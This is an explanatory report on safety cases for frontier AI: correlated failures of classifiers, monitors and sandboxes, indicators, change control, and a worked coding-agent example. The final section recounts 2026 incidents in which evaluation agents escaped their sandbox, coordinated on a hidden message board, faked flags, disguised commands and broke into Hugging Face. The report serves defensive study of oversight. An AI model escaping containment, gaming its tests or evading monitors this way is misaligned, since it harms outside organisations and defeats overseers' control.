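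Safeguards that use different methods can still fail together if they share infrastructure. If the classifier, the monitor and the logging all run in one cloud account, anyone with the administrator's password can switch them off together. An outage could also disable all three, but it would do little harm if the agent stopped automatically whenever its monitor did.

The same team may set every threshold, so pressure to reduce false alarms could loosen the classifier, the monitor and the rules for human review together. All three settings probably also depend on the same capability evaluation, so if it underestimates the model, every safeguard can be too weak at once. The underestimate that left OpenAI's escaped model unmonitored in July 2026 may also have influenced how strong the company thought the sandbox needed to be.

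Finally, a capable model could attack several layers on purpose. The composite company's agents are technically able to read the code of some of their safeguards and try to change it. The company also asks the model to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how one model could weaken a company's defences, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the gaps. The failures might then happen months apart but share one cause. In a similar industrial example from Rausand, damp air in a room ruins several gas detectors one by one.

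Whether two safeguards are independent also depends on the scenario. Refusal training and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may fail fairly independently when a person tries to misuse the model. But a deceptive model can behave well during training and leave anything incriminating out of its written reasoning. Under the four conditions, the pair should then count as at most one layer, and perhaps as none. There is a stronger case for counting a sandbox as a separate layer, provided that the agent cannot change its settings.

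### Evidence that AI systems fail alike

Dung and Mai examined whether techniques for training a safe model share weaknesses. They rated seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, including a sudden jump in ability, early deception by the model, and collusion between AI systems. The cheapest techniques overlap the most:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers.
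- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six of the seven weaknesses. Human feedback has five of those six, all except collusion between AI systems. Combining all three would therefore give a developer much less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

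Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty. In the ratings, the only weakness they clearly share is that the model may generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two techniques, although they knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

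These ratings are the authors' judgement, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table rates iterated amplification, in which a person breaks tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception, but the text says it may be vulnerable. Two techniques can both be open to deception and still fail in different models, so a shared weakness is not a measured correlation between their failures. The paper leaves out monitoring, which may be a useful extra layer because it works differently from training. It does cite one direct demonstration of joint failure, in which Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that human feedback, further fine-tuning and adversarial training could together fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

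*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A developer who upgrades to a more accurate monitor may therefore lose some independence.

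Using another company's model may not make safeguards much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

If the misses of two monitors were correlated to the same degree, the consequences would be serious. For two monitors that each miss a share $q$ of attacks, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the chance that both miss is

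$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

If each monitor misses 10% of attacks ($q = 0.1$), two independent monitors would both miss 1%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.77, they would both miss about 7.9%, so the second monitor would catch only about a fifth of the attacks the first one missed.

That calculation is only an illustration, because it uses forecasting errors rather than missed attacks. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the human range comes from earlier research. Some correlation between forecasting errors is also inevitable, since a surprising event makes everybody wrong in the same direction. Still, the three papers agree well enough that a developer should not assume two AI monitors are independent and needs to test them on the attacks that matter.

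### How layers grow together

A company can make its safeguards less independent without intending to. Suppose it replaces an old monitor with one based on the agent's own model, because maintaining two models is expensive. Later it moves the logs into the main cloud account and sends all the alerts to one team. A coding agent starts maintaining both the classifier and the sandbox, so the same mistake can end up in both. Each change is a sensible saving, and each safeguard may still pass its own test as easily as before.

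People can also be a coupling factor. Carlucci and colleagues include a scenario in which each controller becomes less vigilant because they assume another will deal with the problem. If an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each independently miss 10% of dangerous code changes, together they miss 1%. If the human then starts to trust the AI and misses 30%, the combined figure rises to 3%, even though the AI reviewer has not changed.

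One failure can also overload the next layer. Rausand calls this a cascading failure and treats it separately from common-cause failures. If a classifier lets more bad requests through, the monitor raises more alerts, and reviewers already at their limit read a smaller share of them.

### How to check for independence

The cheapest check is a dependency map, which records what each safeguard needs in order to work. Here is one for an invented company:

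| Safeguard | Depends on | Runs in | Settings controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A small model trained on the main model's answers | Main cloud account | Safety team |
| Monitor | The main model | Main cloud account | Safety team |
| Sandbox | Fixed network rules | Main cloud account | Infrastructure team |
| Human review | The monitor's summaries | Main cloud account | Safety team |

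Anything that appears in more than one row is a possible common cause of failure. A stolen administrator's password could disable all four safeguards. A blind spot in the main model could affect three, and so could a bad decision by the safety team. The sandbox is the most separate, but it still needs its own account. A real map would also need to include passwords, suppliers and the people who maintain each system. The company should update it whenever one of these changes, since an outdated map could omit new dependencies that the safeguards share.

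A map of where safeguards could fail together doesn't show how often they do. To measure that, the developer needs tests with one layer switched off. In normal use, the classifier blocks most bad requests before they reach the monitor, so the company's records can't show what the monitor would have missed. In a closed environment, testers can run a set of harmless imitation attacks past the monitor with the classifier switched off, then run the same attacks past the classifier alone.

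Suppose the classifier and the monitor each miss 100 attacks out of 1,000. If their failures are independent, about ten attacks should get past both. If 60 get past both, the monitor fails on 60% of the attacks that the classifier misses, so its overall miss rate of 10% is badly misleading. Even if no attack got past both, a test of 1,000 attacks would show only that the joint miss rate is probably below 0.3%, which is too weak to support the figure of one in a thousand.

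Developers can also test the shared parts. In a drill, staff could cut off the main cloud account and see which safeguards stop and whether the agents stop with them. Sharing parts is much less dangerous if a safeguard's failure halts the agents. At Buncefield, by contrast, the switch gave no sign that it was disabled.

### Are varied designs worth the cost?

The standard remedy for common-cause failures is to vary the designs, but this is expensive because the developer has to build, tune and staff several systems. The alternatives may also be weaker. If the best monitor uses the strongest model, a different one will probably catch less. The money might be better spent on improving the best monitor.

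The answer depends on what the second monitor does with the attacks that the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

Suppose the best monitor misses 10% of attacks. A second monitor from the same model family also misses 10% overall, but it misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first, so 6% get past both. A cruder monitor of a different kind misses 30% overall, but its misses are independent of the first monitor's, so only 3% get past both. The cruder monitor misses three times as many attacks on its own as the second monitor does, but adding it to the first lets half as many through. Dung and Mai make the same point about research, where a technique that fails more often can deserve priority if it fails on different occasions.

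This reply has limits, because a crude monitor may raise so many false alarms that reviewers miss the first monitor's alerts as well. A monitor with a different design may also make more similar mistakes than expected. A preliminary analysis in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests that even switching to another kind of model architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

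The safer choice is a safeguard that works on a different principle. For example, a network rule can block every address except those on a short approved list. Such a rule takes few resources to run, shares no training data with the agent, and is unaffected by an argument that fools both the agent and its monitor. However, it doesn't prevent harm done through an approved address, and someone has to protect the list from changes.

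## Keeping the safety case up to date

Evaluations, proof tests and dependency maps describe a developer's systems as they were on a particular day. A safety case that cites them starts to go out of date when someone trains a new model, loosens an alert threshold or adds an address to an approved list. To keep the case current, the developer has to decide beforehand which changes would matter and what staff must do when one occurs.

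### One argument from two kinds of evidence

A developer whose model may be dangerous has to show that it satisfies constraint SC-4a, which amounts to

$$\text{strength of the safeguards today} \;\ge\; \text{strength that the model requires}.$$

Capability evaluations determine how reliable the safeguards need to be, and operational assurance measures how reliable they are through planted tests, drills and records of what the monitors covered. A detection rate of 96% means little without an estimate of what the model could do in the 4% of dangerous sessions that go undetected.

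The inequality can become false because the model improved or because the safeguards weakened, so the case should list defeaters for both sides. (A checkpoint, in the table, is a saved version of a model that is still in training.)

| Claim | Evidence | Findings that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards need to be this strong | Capability evaluations of the current model | A new checkpoint; new tools; better prompts; signs of sandbagging |
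| They are this strong today | Planted tests, drills, coverage records | A fall in detection; slower responses; more exemptions; a newly shared weakness |

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) similarly links an argument about the general-purpose model to one about the system around it. The model argument is based on evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), and the system argument covers redundancy, monitoring and human oversight.

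### Expiry dates

An expiry date like the four months in DeepMind's scheming case is a useful backstop, because it limits the damage from changes that nobody noticed. The developer can derive it from the safety margin. Suppose that the safeguards would be strong enough for a model $m$ times as capable as the one tested, and that the relevant ability doubles every $D$ months. The margin then lasts for

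$$T = D \log_2 m$$

months. With a doubling time of four months, a margin of 2 lasts four months and a margin of 1.5 lasts only 2.3. If a new round of evaluations takes a month, the developer with the smaller margin has to begin it less than six weeks after the last one.

The claim lapses on its expiry date, even if nothing seems wrong. Staff must then either renew the evidence or run the model under the restrictions they would apply without that evidence. An expiry date only works if a lapse has consequences, and it won't have any if a manager can extend the date by email.

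### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires companies to keep checking their safety cases against data from operation. They do this with safety performance indicators, each of which sets a limit on a measured quantity and is tied to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain why a measurement alone is not enough. A camera that misses 1% of the objects it should detect may be good enough or dangerously bad, depending on what the car's other sensors catch. Cornering smoothness matters to passengers, but it is an ordinary performance measure unless a safety claim depends on it.

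When an indicator crosses its limit, the corresponding claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator is within its limit, because the indicator doesn't detect every way the claim could fail.

Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as a car's fail-safe switching on unexpectedly, give earlier warning of trouble. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. A frontier developer has even more reason to track leading indicators, since it can't wait for catastrophes to happen before it measures safety.

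An indicator also differs from an alarm on a single machine because it covers the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a company that has budgeted for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If that is the true rate, the fleet has a 63% chance of at least one incident in 100 million kilometres, so one incident is little reason to doubt the company's claim. The chance of three or more is only 8%, so three would be a good reason to doubt it. An AI developer would likewise have to look at missed attacks across all its sessions, because a single one could be within the budget or the start of a trend.

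The response can vary with the danger. Ratiu and colleagues mention driving more slowly, keeping cars out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. A model developer could slow its agents down, withdraw some of their tools or stop them. UL 4600 also requires companies to record which version of the product each measurement came from, and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. A developer that followed both rules could not use a monitor's score on last quarter's model as evidence about this quarter's model.

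### Management of change

Indicators register a change after it has taken effect. Chemical plants also have to examine changes beforehand. The Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* rule, which applies to employers with hazardous chemical processes, lists what they must address before altering one:

- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any new operating procedures;
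- how long the change needs to last;
- who has to authorise it.

Employers must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects. The rule exempts "replacements in kind". For a model developer, swapping a broken server for an identical one would probably qualify. A new tool, a looser alert threshold or a new checkpoint would not, even if the checkpoint had the same product name and similar test scores. The question about duration could be particularly useful for exemptions from safeguards. If an engineer needs an agent to have wider network access for two weeks, the access should end then unless somebody justifies it again.

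A software company may change its systems hundreds of times a day and cannot hold a meeting to review each change. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear operators to classify modifications, including those that could affect safety only indirectly, and to update the safety documents, operating rules and maintenance schedule to match. An AI developer could do the same by letting automated tests clear routine changes and requiring human review for changes to the model, its permissions or its safeguards. The main weakness of this approach is that someone may misclassify a risky change. For example, a busy engineer could easily classify a change like CrowdStrike's faulty configuration update as routine.

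### Periodic review

Change control considers one alteration at a time and can miss a gradual erosion of safety, so nuclear operators also reassess the whole plant at regular intervals. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft revision of its guide, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends a review about every ten years. It divides the work into 14 safety factors, including plant design, ageing, human factors and emergency planning. The operator then considers all the findings together in a global assessment, a step the managers at Buncefield never took.

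The IAEA chose a ten-year interval for safety reviews of nuclear plants because standards, technology, staffing, management and the way a plant operates are all likely to change in that time. At an AI company, most of those can change within months, so ten years would be far too long for a frontier model. A quarterly review seems more suitable, but it would have to be far smaller than a nuclear review, which may take up to three years.

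The draft guide also accepts continuous assessment as an alternative, provided that it meets the same objectives. This would suit a developer with good indicators and strict change control. Someone would still have to examine the combined effect of the changes, including those that no indicator measures. The IAEA also warns that organisations lose the knowledge gained in earlier reviews when the gaps between reviews are long, which could happen quickly at a company where researchers often leave.

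### Operating limits

If the monitor fails overnight, the engineer on duty needs instructions that an expiry date or a quarterly review doesn't provide. American nuclear plants have rules for equipment failures, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* section calls limiting conditions for operation. Each condition sets the minimum performance a piece of equipment needs for the plant to run safely. If the equipment falls below it, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis, and the operator must test regularly to confirm that the plant still meets them.

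If a nuclear plant loses equipment but still has a working backup, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the operator a specified time to restore the equipment or put the plant into a safe condition. Similarly, an AI developer might let its agents work without a monitor for an hour if they stay inside the sandbox and cannot change shared code, then require them to stop. Because the company sets the rule in advance, nobody has to argue for a shutdown as a deadline approaches.

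Stopping has risks of its own. When a reactor's safety equipment is degraded, shutting the reactor down may cause a disturbance that the equipment would have to handle, so the NRC has compared the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run. Similarly, an agent stopped halfway through a change to a database could leave the database unusable. An operating limit should therefore include a safe way to stop, such as reversing the unfinished change and then removing the agent's access. The agent should not decide how long that takes.

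### From test results to a running estimate of risk

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015 for a case that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in December 2024. They proposed a partly automated system that would use safety performance indicators to show when parts of a case need revision, and illustrated it with a template about cyberattack abilities.

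Setting a limit for an indicator requires working out which value corresponds to an acceptable risk. Google DeepMind acknowledged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that although red-team attacks can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, relating that measurement to overall risk needs more research. A month later, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) described one way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

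The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The safety case's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. To support this claim, a red team tries to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give, and records how long the testers needed. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the testers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts.

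An "uplift model" then converts these times into a risk. Let $N$ be the expected number of misuse attempts a year, $L$ the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance of success after investing time $t$, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time that people are willing to invest. The yearly risk is

$$R = N L \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt.$$

Safeguards reduce the risk by making people wait longer for the same help. If a person makes $Q$ requests a day and needs $E(r)$ extra days to get $r$ requests past the safeguards, then

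$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt. Each needs 200 answers, which takes 20 days at ten a day, and then has a 5% chance of success. For simplicity, anyone who gives up sooner has no chance, and further requests add nothing. If four of the ten would persist for 20 days, an assistant without safeguards would lead to an expected 0.2 successes a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days and only one person would persist for all 50, that falls to 0.05. Without any assistant, the expected number is 0.02, so the uplift is 0.03 a year. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, attackers no longer need the extra 30 days, and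 the uplift rises to 0.18 a year, six times as much.

The developer in the example therefore keeps testing after release. The red team continues to look for weaknesses and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks that a novice could find or buy. When the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. However, the safety case counts the month from when the developer identifies the problem, so slow detection would reduce the margin. If a jailbreak circulated unnoticed for ten weeks, only about three of the 13 weeks would remain. The method also offers little protection against someone who can do serious harm within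 days or with a handful of requests. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats for future work.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for it is the developer's own procedural commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. This evidence would not show whether the developer's staff had gradually granted exemptions. The continuing tests might detect the effect of exemptions if the red team faced the same settings as real users, but the case would be stronger with indicators that track safeguard coverage and exemptions.

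The paper shows that test results can be connected to a risk threshold and a decision, but it doesn't establish the risk of any real assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from expert judgement, and warn that very cautious estimates could lead to false alarms. Britain's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents the method as one possible approach in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, and expects developers to adapt it.

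### Automated go or no-go decisions

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI-26) proposes that software should assemble much of the safety case and decide whether a release may go ahead. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record of the property tested, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the contents of the tested file. If the file changes, its hash no longer matches, so an old score cannot be carried over to a new model unnoticed.

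Rules then combine the records. One rule might accept a performance score only if another record shows that the model's training finished properly. A policy checks the results and returns "go" or "no-go". When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it. This should make the process fast enough for companies that release updates every day.

The paper's worked example is a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and the system calculates a new accuracy of 92%. Some weeks after release, checks on a sample of 1,000 answers show that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. This is above the policy's 3% limit, so an engineer receives an alert. Because the rate is also above 4%, the system automatically restores the previous version.

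This example is a useful illustration of how the parts connect, which is all Zhao claims for it. It does not test whether such a gate would stop a dangerous release at a frontier company. Sabotage is harder to count than factual errors because it is rare and a model may conceal it. The 92% average can also mislead, since a user who asks only about the new material would face an error rate of 20%. The score of the weakest part is usually a better guide for a safeguard that attackers can probe. Zhao uses the minimum in a different example, which combines two models.

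### One month with a coding agent

Here is an invented case for a company whose coding agent works on its internal software. The top claim is that staff can stop the agent before it does serious harm to the company's code or systems. A capability evaluation found that the agent would need at least 60 minutes to do such harm. The rest of the argument depends on four claims about the safeguards:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Day 1 |
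|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor notices dangerous sessions | Detection in 200 planted tests a week | At least 92% | 96% |
| The monitor sees nearly all of the agent's work | Share of sessions covered | At least 99% | 99.6% |
| Staff act in time | Slowest drill of the week, from dangerous action to shutdown | At most 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
| The agent can reach only approved systems | Open exemptions from the network rules | At most 10 | 6 |

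The case expires after 60 days, or as soon as the company puts a different model into use.

**On day 8, a stronger checkpoint arrives.** The evidence for the 60-minute figure doesn't apply to it, because the evaluators tested the old model. The top claim may still be true for the new checkpoint, but it has no support. Under the change procedure, the old model stays in service while the evaluators test its successor. On day 11 they report that the new checkpoint could do serious harm in 40 minutes. The 30-minute limit on shutdowns is still short enough, but the margin has shrunk from 30 minutes to ten.

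**On day 12, detection falls to 88%.** In planted tests with the new checkpoint, the monitor misses 24 of 200 dangerous sessions, up from eight with the old one. The claim that the monitor notices dangerous sessions is therefore false for the new checkpoint, although it still holds for the model in service. The release can't go ahead. Engineers retrain the monitor on sessions from the new checkpoint, and a separate team writes new planted tests so that the monitor can't pass by recognising the old ones. On day 20, the retrained monitor detects 94% of dangerous sessions.

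The company could have reached a "go" much faster by lowering the limit to 85%. To justify that, the person responsible for the case would have had to show that the top claim still held with three times as many misses, from a model that also does damage more quickly.

**Day 23: exemptions reach 14.** Engineers preparing for the new checkpoint have asked for access to extra websites and internal services, and their managers have approved each request separately. The claim that the agent can reach only approved systems is now false for the old model too. That model is in daily use, so the problem cannot wait for the release decision. Under the operating limit, staff cannot grant new exemptions and have 24 hours to get back below the limit. If they miss that deadline, every agent with an exemption loses access to shared code. Security staff close five exemptions that nobody needs, leaving nine.

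The evaluators then have to recheck the 40-minute figure, because they had assumed that the network rules were fully in force. They find that none of the nine remaining exemptions gives the agent a faster route to serious harm. On day 29 the company approves a revised case for the new checkpoint, with a new expiry date. Coverage and response times stayed within their limits throughout, so a manager who followed only those two indicators would have seen nothing unusual.

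### When indicators become targets

People tend to improve whatever number their managers watch, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team behind the monitor could raise its detection rate by asking for easier planted tests. Engineers could cut the number of exemptions from 14 to three by merging them into broader ones, which would improve the indicator but make the agent more dangerous.

Better indicators can reduce the temptation. The Dutch public health institute RIVM recommends indicators that have a causal link with the risk and that the company can attach a concrete action to. By that standard, the number of systems an exempted agent can reach is a better measure than the number of exemptions. It also helps if the people who write the tests don't build the safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends separating the red team from the safeguard developers for a related reason, to avoid shared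 blind spots.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-SPIs" registers losses that the lower-level indicators gave no warning of. Another shows when new violations arrive before analysts have finished with the previous ones, and a third shows when a response has failed to prevent further violations. These checks are sensible, but Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated them. The first also works only after a loss, which should ideally be very rare at a frontier developer. Surprise tests by outsiders would probably reveal a gamed indicator sooner.

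Automation can also make a "go" look objective when it depends on many human choices. For Zhao's chatbot, the paper suggests that errors rose because users had started to ask about topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version would probably have had the same gap, so restoring it might not have helped. The software acted on someone's earlier assumption that a high error rate meant a bad release. The limit can also cause false alarms, since about one in 50 samples of 1,000 answers would reach 3% by chance even if the true error rate stayed at 2%.

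Supporters can reply that a written report also contains hidden judgements, and that a numerical limit in a policy file is easier to find and challenge than a vague sentence deep in a report. For questions that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes signed expert statements, without which the software could not approve a release. This would put a person's name to the judgement, but signing could become a formality. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can become mere paperwork when a company adopts the documents without the way of thinking behind them. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan had highlighted the same danger.

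It is reasonable to let software withdraw an agent's permissions but not restore them. The software can mark a claim as false and restrict the agent as soon as a measurement crosses its limit. Before the permissions are restored, a named person has to explain in writing why the claim is true again, or why a different limit is safe. A mistaken stop wastes time and occasionally damages a database, but a mistaken restart could do far more harm. American nuclear regulation is stricter. After a reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the regulator agrees.

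## What developers changed after the agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. A safeguard no longer matched the model it contained, several protections depended on one service, and staff restarted a test without knowing what their colleagues had found. OpenAI spent the following months rebuilding its safeguards.

### What OpenAI was testing

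The ExploitGym evaluation measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of hidden data called a "flag". OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model of similar scale that it did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work but not these evaluations. These gaps left the sandbox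 as the main safeguard.

Switching off the classifiers was reasonable, since they would have lowered the scores. The missing monitors are harder to explain, because a monitor that only watches should not affect a score. The standing instructions might also have helped. OpenAI later found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

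OpenAI let agents in the sandbox install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to contact the internet and one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Using passwords and keys that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

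The trouble appears to have started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to generate flags without solving anything. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how they obtained flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

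The episode also undermined the evaluation as evidence of the agents' abilities. An agent could have submitted a correct flag without having the skill the flag was supposed to prove, and its score would then overstate its ability. However, the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, so a score for one isolated agent would understate what many connected agents can do.

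### Warnings before the alarm

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | A team saw some of this activity around the same time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was not required |
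| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, which they already controlled | Security staff rebuilt the service and removed the agents' access |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI investigated an alert and began to stop the evaluations |

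Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice or act on several warnings. The 27 June alert is the most troubling because detection worked. Responders knew which evaluation was involved and that its agents were using the package service to communicate and reach other systems, yet they let the evaluation continue.

The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using it in May. One part of the company therefore knew of a defeater for a claim that another part was relying on. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, after security staff had closed the routes they knew about. Within about a day, the agents found another way out through the same service. OpenAI removed the service from this research environment only after the July breach.

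Slow decisions can give agents time to do harm, as happened on 19 July. The security monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the evaluations until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. To prevent this, staff would have had to respond within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert.

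METR's investigation supports the account of how the agents behaved. It does not support the account of how OpenAI responded, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside its scope. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all dated 7 July or later. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses.

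The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on one point. METR found that agents had disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a more basic record than the transcripts METR examined. A safety case that relies on monitoring would need to show that they do.

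### An evaluation is a hazardous operation

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, that some dated back to April, and that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems.

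A capability evaluation can itself be dangerous, though developers usually treat it as a source of evidence about danger. To run one, they give a capable model a harmful task, remove some of its safeguards and encourage it to keep trying. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents in its test, so even rare misbehaviour was likely to occur.

This kind of evaluation therefore needs its own safety case. The sandbox has to match the model's abilities, but developers run the test to find out what those abilities are. A developer can address this by assuming that the model is above the threshold until the results show otherwise. The developer can also start with a few agents and scale up only after checking what they did.

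OpenAI's data also support increasing reasoning effort gradually, because agents that used more reasoning were more likely to find and join the message board. Developers could review the logs from low-effort runs before allowing longer ones, although some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the long runs.

Removing impossible tasks would help too, but testers cannot always tell which ones are. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

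### August: pauses and a new rule for alerts

After the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

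OpenAI also set two time limits for its monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, responders have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second limit is the more important change because responders would need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. "The activity is real but belongs to a test" would not be a sufficient reason. The rule would still have failed if somebody had classed the June alert as minor.

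These limits are targets, and OpenAI has not published how often its staff meet them. The 20% increase in computing from monitoring is the company's own estimate, and it applies only to the workloads it monitors. If those workloads used half of the computing that a company needs to run its models, monitoring would raise the total by 10%.

### September: another escape and a set of guidelines

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements took effect, an OpenAI research model exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

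The network restrictions failed again despite two months of work, but this time monitoring caught the failure. That is good evidence for combining containment with monitoring. However, the 15-minute detection time is a single measurement by OpenAI, from an escape that the monitors noticed. It cannot serve as an average because any escape they missed would not appear in the record.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. The Indian Express groups them under alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident,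 including in their performance reviews.

Many of the proposals correspond to something that went wrong in July:

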